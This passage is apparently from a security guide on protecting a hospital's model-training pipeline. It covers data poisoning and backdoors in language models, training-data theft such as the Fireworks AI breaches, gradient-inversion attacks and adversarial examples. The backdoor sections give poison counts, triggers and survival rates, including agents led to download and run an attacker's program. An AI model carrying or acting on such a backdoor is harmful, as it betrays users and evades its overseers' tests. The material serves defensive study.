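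These rules work best when honest participants send similar updates. They become less reliable as the participants' data differ more, according to the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026). If a children's hospital, a cancer centre and two general hospitals honestly propose 0.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 4.0, the median is 1.25. An attacker who sends 3.9 raises it to 2.0 without looking unusual. Averaging the updates in small groups before applying the rule helps somewhat. An attacker who can register under many names can also outvote the honest participants, so the server has to verify who is taking part.

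Robust aggregation also requires several participants to compute comparable updates. If each participant holds a different part of the model, the server has no other update for that part to compare against. The hospital group controls all 64 of its GPUs, so ordinary averaging is fine for its own run.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier researchers usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage, making the attack harder. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

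The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

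Souly and colleagues chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from a real document, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. They measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In earlier pretraining work that they cite, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, about 600 times that share.

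The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the hospital's situation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. In another experiment, a trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

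Later work on fine-tuning found similar numbers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or 90 examples in a dataset of 24,500, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also describes attacks that needed tens of examples. At the hospital, 90 notes would be less than 0.05% of the data. The number needed depends on the training settings, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a learning rate 16 times higher cut it from 90 to 20.

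Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of simple behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more poisoned data. They also acknowledge that they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Researchers addressed that gap in 2026, though none of the experiments described here repeated the comparison across model sizes with a fixed number of documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

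One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could appear in a user's own request. Each agent had 32 attempts at every task, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. After all the clean training, the attack using file paths succeeded on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. The attack using the rare string succeeded on only 10.5% of tasks in the largest model.

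The 92.7% result came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Imitation conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model the rule as a fact, and that later training in tool use doesn't correct it.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. The bias was clear after pretraining, but clean fine-tuning removed more of it in the larger models. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) tested an attack in which a dishonest participant in shared fine-tuning added a backdoor to a 1-billion-weight model.

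| Experiment | Before further clean training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo answers in German | Over 80% success | Below 30%, after 100 or more corrective examples |
| Hu and colleagues: 4-billion-weight agent, file-path trigger | Low, as the model had not yet learned to act as an agent | 92.7% success |
| Graf and colleagues: 1.3-billion-weight model, 0.1% poison | 19.0 points more bias than a clean model | 2.6 points more |
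| *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*: crafted updates | Up to 94% success | About 60% |

The experiments measure different things, so they can't show whether large commercial models are more or less vulnerable than small ones. According to the TrojAI report, poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four attack goals, but the fourth, a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, mostly faded.

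The 250-document figure is not a general threshold. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of tasks, in a single run. Making a model produce gibberish takes far less poison than gaining reliable control of an agent. The hospital's backdoor is simple, a phrase that changes an urgency level, so the lower fine-tuning figures are safer to plan for.

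### What a random audit can find

A hospital might ask clinicians to read a random sample of its notes. If k of N notes are poisoned, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

A random sample of 1,000 notes from a set of 200,000, of which 250 are poisoned, has about a 71% chance of including at least one poisoned note. If 250 documents are poisoned among 100 million, the same sample size gives a chance of about 0.25%, and reaching 95% would require reading about 1.2 million documents. Random reading is practical for a fine-tuning set but almost useless for web data, where the number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

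Sampling catches a poisoned note only if the reader recognises it. A false note may look like an ordinary letter with a questionable urgency level, which honest staff also sometimes assign. If a reader recognises a fraction r of the poisoned notes, k/N in the formula becomes rk/N. The table shows the effect for the hospital if readers recognise one in five.

| Poisoned notes among 200,000 | Chance that 1,000 notes include one | Chance that readers recognise one | Notes to read for a 95% chance of recognising one |
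|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 71% | 22% | About 12,000 |
| 90 | 36% | 9% | About 33,000 |

A program can check all the notes for patterns that a human reader would miss. For instance, it can list phrases that appear in a few dozen notes and almost always come with the same urgency level. A clinician can then read those notes together, since ninety notes with the same odd phrase look much more suspicious side by side than one at a time.

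### Defences when the attacker knows about them

An attacker can often learn which defences a target uses, especially if the target relies on public tools. A defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it offers little protection against poisoning, because attackers can take their time preparing the poisoned examples before training begins.

**Content hashes** work well against one narrow attack, changing data after its hash has been recorded. Knowing about the hash doesn't help an attacker make such a change undetected, but it encourages them to tamper with the data before the hash is recorded. The hospital should record a hash of each note as it leaves the records system and check it before training. A false note typed into the records system will still pass this check. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, are weaker because an attacker can craft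 a different image with a matching hash.

**Source limits** cap how much any person or website can contribute. If the hospital accepts at most 20 corrections from each nurse between reviews, an attacker who wants to add 90 needs five accounts. The limit is stronger where extra accounts are hard to get, as in a hospital, than where they are easy to get, as in a comment section. Developers who collect web text can leave out comments or give less weight to pages that let anyone post.

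**Deduplication** removes repeated documents, but in Graf and colleagues' tests it didn't affect whether poisoned pages survived. A short comment on many different pages doesn't make them duplicates. An attacker can also have a language model write every document differently, as Hu and colleagues did by combining 10,000 technical topics with 50 writing styles.

Quality filters remove many poisoned pages, but they also remove many clean ones. Graf and colleagues' filters rejected about 94% of the pages with inserted comments and about 93% of similar pages with genuine comments. An attacker can test documents on the public filters before posting them, or post more documents to make up for those rejected. Having a language model rewrite the training text removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. A filter that is a trained model can also misjudge text written to fool it.

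**Anomaly detection** looks for examples that differ from the rest, such as strings the model finds very hard to predict. It should catch documents like those in the gibberish experiment, but poison is much harder to detect if it is ordinary prose and the trigger is a normal file path. The hospital's search for phrases tied to one urgency level has the same weakness, since an attacker who expects it can use a combination of common words instead of one odd phrase.

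**Backdoor tests** on the finished model are valuable when they find a backdoor, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists unless the tester knows the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on standard tests, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger. Guessing close to the trigger may not be enough, because similar-looking phrases usually left the model's behaviour unchanged in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

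**Clean retraining** can mean training the suspect model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues got the most encouraging results, sharply reducing the German backdoor with 50 to 100 examples. But those examples showed the model answering German questions in English, the opposite of the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't write them. An attacker can also prepare for retraining. In the decentralised experiment, safety training erased a backdoor that the attacker added all at once, but a version added in small steps survived.

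Deleting the suspect notes and fine-tuning once more from the original base model is more dependable. This works only if the hospital can identify the poisoned notes, and it can't remove a backdoor that came with the base model.

The hospital can also limit what a successful backdoor achieves. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because such checks don't depend on finding the trigger. The hospital's model only proposes an urgency level, and a nurse decides. This is a real defence as long as the nurses have time to read the letters. The hospital should keep it even if the model's test results are excellent.

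An auditor can check these defences without harming the model:

- Recompute the hash of every note in the training set and compare it with the record made at export. Any mismatch is a failure.
- Choose 50 notes at random and trace each to the person who wrote it and the person who set its urgency level. If staff can't trace a note, they should remove it from the set.
- List everyone who could add or change notes, labels or corrections since the last run, and compare the largest contributors with the agreed limits.
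- Make a separate copy of the dataset, add 100 false notes with an invented phrase, and give reviewers a sample that includes them without saying which they are. The share they recognise is the value of r for the audit formula. Delete the copy afterwards so that nobody trains on it.

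## Controlling who can read the training data

A thief can copy a note without changing its hash, so the hospital has no change to look for, unlike when an attacker poisons the notes. The thief can also take the note from whichever copy has the weakest protection, so the hospital needs to know how many copies exist.

### Where the notes are during a run

Suppose the hospital has also paid a contractor to check the urgency levels on 5,000 of the notes. During a run, patients' text then exists in all of these places.

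| Place | What it holds | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Source records system | Every patient's full record | The account that exports the notes can often read far more than the export needs |
| Labelling contractor | 5,000 notes, plus any copies its staff download | The contractor's staff, software and own suppliers are outside the hospital's control |
| Data store | The exported set of 200,000 | A loose permission, a leaked key or a sharing link opens the whole folder |
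| Cache on each training machine | Notes already converted to tokens | Anyone who controls the machine can turn the tokens back into text |
| Logs | Notes that caused an error, and examples printed to show progress | Logs often go to a monitoring service that many more people can read |
| Debugging sample | A few hundred notes in a notebook or on a laptop | Nobody lists it, and the notebook saves its output beside the code |
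| Checkpoints | Weights that may have memorised passages, and sometimes the batch in progress | Engineers share checkpoints as models and forget that they may contain patients' text |
| Backups | Earlier versions of everything above | Backups outlast the originals and often have separate permissions |

The 200,000 notes are about 2 kilobytes each, or roughly 400 megabytes in total, which is small enough for a thief to carry on a phone. The model's weights take up 40 times as much space.

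### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

An organisation that gives a supplier a copy of its training data depends on that supplier's security. In October 2026, intruders twice gained access to some customers' data at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers.

The first intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials. Fireworks noticed on 6 October and published a bulletin on 9 October, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had read environment variables used in evaluation jobs, and that it had found no sign of access to datasets or training data. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the later correction that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set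 of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models.

The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October. The next day they went through it to the machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks says it detected and stopped this intrusion the same day.

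Fireworks has confirmed both routes and the kinds of data involved. It attributes the first breach to a well-known criminal group that wanted to sell access to language models at other people's expense. The size of the second breach is less certain. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files. The company statements quoted in the press don't include a file count.

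Three customers have described what they lost, and each account bears on a different control.

Uber had set up a cloud storage area specifically for Fireworks' work. The thief copied images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, and Uber notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Uber's alerts were on but did not go off, because the thief used valid credentials and the usual data routes. The credentials opened none of Uber's other systems, which is good evidence for giving a supplier separate storage. Uber dates the theft to 7 October, a day after Fireworks first noticed the intruder. If both dates are right, suspending every customer key on 6 October might have prevented the theft.

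Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent Fireworks transcripts of its users' conversations with an AI assistant for a model to classify. Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the data first appeared to be synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection and deleted its files at Fireworks the next morning. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and by 8 November Notion had confirmed the list. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most did not include the author's name or workspace number, but they contained everything users had typed, including any passwords.

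The code editor Cursor suffered the longest chain of consequences, in which a stolen key that could only read old data led to the distribution of hostile software. Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks for a storage folder of session records from its coding assistant. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains that the records came mostly from 2025, from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on their data. Some records contained working credentials, which the thief used to enter Cursor's other tools. The thief then obtained a credential for Cursor's extension marketplace and, on 29 October, replaced a popular extension with a hostile version. Up to 5,000 users received it in about 11 hours, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

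Fireworks was not an isolated case. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents in October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to one group, but many of the attackers targeted environment variables.

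### Data left open to anyone

Some owners expose training data by mistake. In 2023 Wiz found that a link Microsoft's AI researchers had published for downloading image recognition models opened their entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and internal messages. The link used a shared access signature, a web address with permission built into it. It let visitors read, change and delete files, and would not have expired until 2051. Microsoft revoked the link two days after Wiz's report and said it had exposed no customer data. Such links are hard to control because anyone with the account's key can create one, and the cloud service keeps no list of them.

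The hospital could easily expose its data through an ordinary configuration mistake, as two companies did in 2024. Veritone, a US government contractor, left databases with about 550 gigabytes of data open to the internet, some of it AI training data. Its database software did not require a password by default, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024). WotNot, a chatbot supplier, changed the access policy on a storage folder for one use and did not check the result. eWeek's *346K Medical Records And Passports Compromised In AI Chatbot ‘WotNot’ Security Failure* reports that the folder held more than 346,000 files, including diagnoses and test results.

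Companies that prepare training data are attractive targets because they hold data from several customers. Mercor, which supplies such data, confirmed in 2026 that the LiteLLM attack had exposed material it was collecting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026). Intelligibberish is a website with no named author, so this claim is weaker evidence than the disclosures by Fireworks' customers.

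### Rebuilding notes from shared gradients

Federated learning keeps each hospital's notes in place, but the hospital sends out updates computed from those notes, and an attacker can sometimes use the updates to reconstruct them. Dang and colleagues warn of the same leak wherever machines exchange gradients that each has computed on its own share of the data, as the hospital's GPUs do.

The simplest case needs no search. A layer of a neural network can take a list of numbers x, multiply it by weights W and add constants b, giving y = Wx + b. For a single example, the gradients are

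∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)xᵀ and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y.

Each row of the first gradient is the input multiplied by a number that appears in the second gradient. If the input is (2, 5) and the number is 0.1, the row is (0.2, 0.5). Dividing the row by 0.1 gives the input exactly.

When that shortcut fails, the attacker can search for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker needs the model's weights θ, which every participant has, and the observed gradient g.

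1. The attacker makes up an input x′ and computes the gradient it would produce.
2. The attacker measures the mismatch, D = ‖∇_θL(θ; x′) − g‖².
3. The attacker adjusts x′ to make D smaller and repeats until the two gradients nearly agree.

A larger batch makes the inputs harder to recover, because the attacker sees only the average. If we add a second input, (4, 1), with the number 0.3, the average row becomes (0.7, 0.4) and the average number becomes 0.2. Dividing the row by the number gives (3.5, 2), which matches neither input.

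Large batches protect text less than this suggests. In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) rebuilt batches of up to 128 short texts almost word for word from their gradients. Each row of a layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors that represent the tokens in the batch, so an attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and discard those whose vectors could not be part of such a sum. The test works while the number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the layer's width (the length of each vector).

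A typical model with 8 billion weights has a width of 4,096. If the hospital's notes average 500 tokens, the attack can easily recover a note from the gradient of one GPU, which handles one note. The average over 64 notes covers about 32,000 tokens, so the test should no longer recover whole notes, though it might still reveal some words. The hospital should encrypt the traffic between its machines, because an eavesdropper there could see gradients before they are fully averaged.

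Secure aggregation gives a group of hospitals similar protection against the central server. Suppose hospital A wants to send 3 and hospital B wants to send 5. They secretly agree on a random number, say 40. A adds it and sends 43, B subtracts it and sends −35, and the server can work out only the sum, 8. Full protocols do this for every pair of participants and every weight, and still work when participants drop out.

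How well secure aggregation protects updates depends on who is dishonest. With two participants, each can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's. With more, the server can work out one participant's update if all the others help it. Dang and colleagues also note the extra computing and communication. For the hospitals, a more serious drawback is that the server can't take the median of updates it can't see, so basic secure aggregation rules out the robust aggregation that limits poisoning.

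### Holding fewer notes and fewer identifiers

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. Its recommendations include access controls, encryption, privacy-preserving techniques and secure deletion. The guidance is expert advice and does not measure how much each practice reduces theft, so the incidents better show where each practice fails.

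The simplest protection is to leave data out of the export. Training requires the letter and the urgency level, not the patient's address or insurance number. The hospital can also train trial models on 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 notes. If accuracy stops improving at 100,000, the remaining notes add risk without making the model more accurate.

Removing identifiers from the remaining text is harder, because names and dates appear in the middle of sentences. Suppose each note contains five identifiers and a program finds 99% of them. It will miss about 10,000 identifiers across the set, and nearly 5% of the notes will contain at least one. Even if every identifier is removed, the remaining details can reveal who the patient is. A letter about a local mayor's skiing accident identifies the patient without a name, and a rare disease combined with an age and a small town may do the same.

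Notion's transcripts had the same problem, because the labels were removed but the free text was left intact. The hospital should treat de-identified notes as patient data that is less dangerous but still needs every other control. If it replaces each patient's name with a random code, it can still find one person's notes later. The list that links codes to names should stay with the records department.

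### Keys, permissions and records of reading

Cloud providers usually encrypt stored files by default, but the storage service decrypts them for any account with permission to read them. The encryption therefore protects the data from someone who steals a disk, but not from a thief who can log in to such an account.

The hospital gets more from encryption if a separate team controls the keys. Each export has its own data key, and a key management service keeps a master key that encrypts the data key. To read the notes, a program then needs permission from the storage administrators and from the key administrators. The sharing link at Microsoft would have been much less harmful if the files behind it had been encrypted this way, because the link carried no right to the key. An intruder who controls the training job still gets the notes, since the job must decrypt them. (Trusted execution narrows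 that gap on the provider's side.)

The training job's identity should be allowed to use the key for only one export, and only until the run ends. Cloud services don't always limit access this way by default. In 2024, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that custom training jobs on Google's Vertex AI ran with far more access than they needed, including read and write access to every storage folder in the project. SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* reports that Google fixed the flaws. A customer can still recreate the problem by giving every job the same powerful account.

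Logging who read what is often optional and costs extra, but the hospital should pay for it. Uber's experience suggests that alerts for unknown users are not enough. The hospital knows when its jobs run and how many notes each should read, so it can also set an alert for reads outside those limits. It can also put a decoy file of invented patients in the folder, leave it off the list of files the training job opens, and set an alert for any read of it. A thief who copies the whole folder will trigger that alert, even with the job's own credentials, but one who has seen the list can avoid the decoy.

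### Outbound traffic

Slowing the connection out of the training environment works for large models but not for the notes, which would take only 53 minutes to copy out at one megabit per second.

The list of approved destinations is the better control, but people often approve the cloud provider's entire storage service because the job writes its checkpoints there. A thief can then open an account with the same provider and copy the notes into it. The rule should name only the hospital's own storage accounts.

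### Deletion dates and suppliers

Every copy in the inventory needs a deletion date. Caches and debugging samples can be deleted when the run ends, and logs after a few weeks. Most of the stolen Cursor records were at least nine months old, which shows the risk of keeping data that has no current use. Notion deleted its data promptly, but only after the theft.

But the hospital can't delete everything, because it may later need to find poisoned notes or retrain without them. It can keep one encrypted copy and the list of hashes, while the records department holds the key. When the copy's deletion date arrives, destroying the key makes the copy and its encrypted backups unreadable. Forgotten unencrypted copies will still be readable, so the hospital has to search for those.

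Contracts should apply the same rules to suppliers. The labelling contractor should work inside the hospital's system, where staff can read notes but not download them. If that is impossible, the contract should name every subcontractor who can reach the notes, forbid other uses, set a deletion date, and require notice within a day of a suspected breach. A contract can't prevent a theft, however. WotNot advised its clients to delete sensitive files after transferring them, but did not enforce this.

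The hospital also needs a plan for the first notice, which may be wrong. Fireworks' early account left out the datasets, and Notion's first information suggested that test data was involved. In two thefts that Wiz traced, someone tried the stolen keys within 30 minutes. So the hospital should revoke a supplier's keys at once, assume that the thief took everything the supplier could read, and lower that estimate only when there is evidence in the logs that less was taken.

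An auditor can test each control with invented patients, so that the tests expose nobody.

| Control | Test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Put a note with a unique phrase through a short trial run, then search every system for the phrase and its tokens | The phrase turns up somewhere the inventory doesn't list |
| Collecting less | Pick five exported fields and ask which result depends on each | Nobody can give a reason for a field |
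| Removing identifiers | Have two people read 400 random notes from the export | They find a name or number. Even if they find none, up to 0.75% of notes (1,500) could still contain one, at 95% confidence |
| Separate keys | Open a note with an account that has storage permission but no key permission | The text is readable |
| Access per job | Have a job try to read another project's folder, then reuse its credential after the run | Either attempt succeeds |
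| Logs of reads | Copy the decoy file at three in the morning on a Sunday, using valid credentials | No person responds within the agreed time |
| Outbound limits | From a training machine, send a harmless file to the auditor's own account with the same cloud provider | The file arrives |
| Deletion | Take a run whose deletion date has passed and try to restore its notes from backup | The notes come back in readable form |
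| Suppliers | Announce a practice breach, then time how long staff take to disable the supplier's keys and list what it could read | Staff can't find every key, or have to ask the supplier what it holds |

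## Testing for evasion: inputs crafted to fool the trained model

Someone who can't reach the notes, the code or the machines may still be able to send text to a model. Researchers call an input crafted for evasion an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, changes how the model learns, so adding it later requires retraining the model. An intruder who copies the weights during training can also compute exact gradients, which are the best guide to crafting inputs that fool the model.

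The training environment also depends on trained models to sort its own data. Suppose the hospital filters new notes and nurses' corrections with a small classifier that scores each one for signs of poisoning. A clinician reads anything that scores above a threshold, and the rest enters the training set. An attacker who words a false note so that it scores low has used evasion to poison the hospital's model. Trained models that remove names or scan files have the same weakness.

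### How small changes add up

The attacker starts with an input x whose correct label is y, and looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

max L(θ; x + δ, y), with δ restricted to a permitted set S.

Without the restriction, the attacker could swap a picture of a dog for one of a cat, which wouldn't reveal a weakness in the model. For images, S usually lets each pixel value change by at most ε, which is called an L∞ limit. A common choice for ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see.

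Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ; x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a filter scores an input by multiplying each of its 1,000 features by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. The attacker shifts each feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 2. If the filter converts a score s into a probability of poison using 1/(1 + e^−s), lowering the score from 1 to −1 reduces that probability from 73% to 27%.

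Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, so they would typically move the score by about 0.06. An auditor who tests a filter with random typing errors therefore learns little about how it would handle a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over thousands of inputs. When they trained a network on randomly altered images, it still misclassified more than 86% of their adversarial examples.

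Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ; xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if a step goes too far. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step because the gradient changes as the input moves. To test whether PGD often gets stuck on poor solutions, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, so a different starting point would rarely have helped the attacker much.

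In text, the gradient can only rank substitutions, so the attacker tries the highest-ranked ones and repeats. If each word in a 500-word note has ten acceptable replacements, a tester can try all 5,000 single-word changes and know for certain whether any of them fools the filter. But there are more than 10^16 ways to change five words, so beyond very small edits the tester has to rely on a search that may miss an edit that works.

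Defining S is also harder for text. NIST gives the example of a forbidden word drawn as a picture in keyboard characters. A person reads the same word, but a chatbot that refused a request with the word typed normally answered it when the word was drawn.

### Attackers with weights, queries or a similar model

An attacker who holds the weights can run PGD directly, while one without them can run it on another model and hope that the result transfers. Mądry and colleagues compared these attackers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The table shows its accuracy against seven steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255.

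| Where the attacker computed the gradients | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The same network design with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Secrecy therefore helped, but much less against an attacker who could repeat the training method. An attacker could do this if the hospital built its filter from a public model using a published method.

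An attacker who can only send queries has two main options. If the filter returns a score, the attacker can make small edits to a note and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only "accept" or "review", the attacker can look for the boundary between the two answers and move along it. The hospital should hide the score from anyone who submits notes, since this removes the easier option and has no drawback. The limit of 20 corrections per nurse between reviews also helps, because an attack may take 1,000 queries, and one nurse's account would need 50 review periods to send that many.

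Real attackers often use none of this mathematics. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. As well as gradient attacks, a test of the hospital's filter should include misspellings, unusual abbreviations and text copied from genuine letters.

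### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training run. The aim is to find the weights that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted version of each example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model does well on those versions. In practice, the training program takes a batch, runs several steps of PGD on each example, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered batch. With seven PGD steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one, so a run could take roughly eight times as long.

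The attack used in training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step method with a large ε learned to recognise that method's changes and had no resistance to PGD. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, gave every image the same label because they were too small to learn both the task and the defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the results on image classifiers. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records any lower accuracy that a better attack achieves. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

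| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading model, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) presents the leading model, which used 300 million extra synthetic images. The paper estimates that matching human performance with current techniques would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. Some of the model's "errors" are reasonable, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target. In a small study, people judged that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

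*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much this protection reduces accuracy on unaltered images by comparing 184 defended models from RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable of the three because it is the only one that used exact matches throughout.

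The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's study classified 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.12% under AutoAttack with changes to each pixel limited to 4/255. The best undefended model reached 91.00% on unaltered images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these 2026 comparisons describe methods that are already two years old.

Judging by these percentages, the hospital should probably expect adversarial training to help substantially but still leave many successful attacks, although it can't use them to predict how a text filter will perform. The hospital also has to measure the filter's accuracy on genuine notes before and after adversarial training, because staff will soon switch off a filter that sends too many of those notes to clinicians.

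### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee within a fixed distance

Adversarial training doesn't prove that stronger attacks will fail, but randomised smoothing proves that changes to an input up to a certain size won't alter the model's answer. The model classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can only slightly shift how often each answer appears, so it can't overturn a large majority.

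If the noise has standard deviation σ, the guaranteed distance is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

as *Position* (2025) sets out. Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the leading answer's share, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. No change with a total length below 0.64 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can alter the answer, whichever method the attacker uses. The estimates come from random samples, so the guarantee itself has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

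The guaranteed distances are short. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods by certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds up to a stated distance. It measures distance as the sum of the changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The strongest earlier method in its CIFAR-10 comparison certified 69.8% of images at a distance of 0.5, and 29.2% at 3.0. By the same measure, the 8/255 limit allows a total change of about 96, so these percentages can't be compared with RobustBench's.

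Smoothing also depends on training. Models trained without noisy images certified only 7% to 13%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

The sampling takes a lot of compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard method uses up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds per image with 10,000 copies, compared with 80 seconds for older methods. The Laplace-bridged method is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, according to its developers.

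The guarantee's limited scope is a bigger obstacle for the hospital than speed. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and the hospital's filter is a clear example. The guarantee covers only small numerical changes to an input. An attacker who rewrites a sentence makes a large numerical change, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even if a clinician would read both versions the same way.

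### How an evaluation gives false comfort

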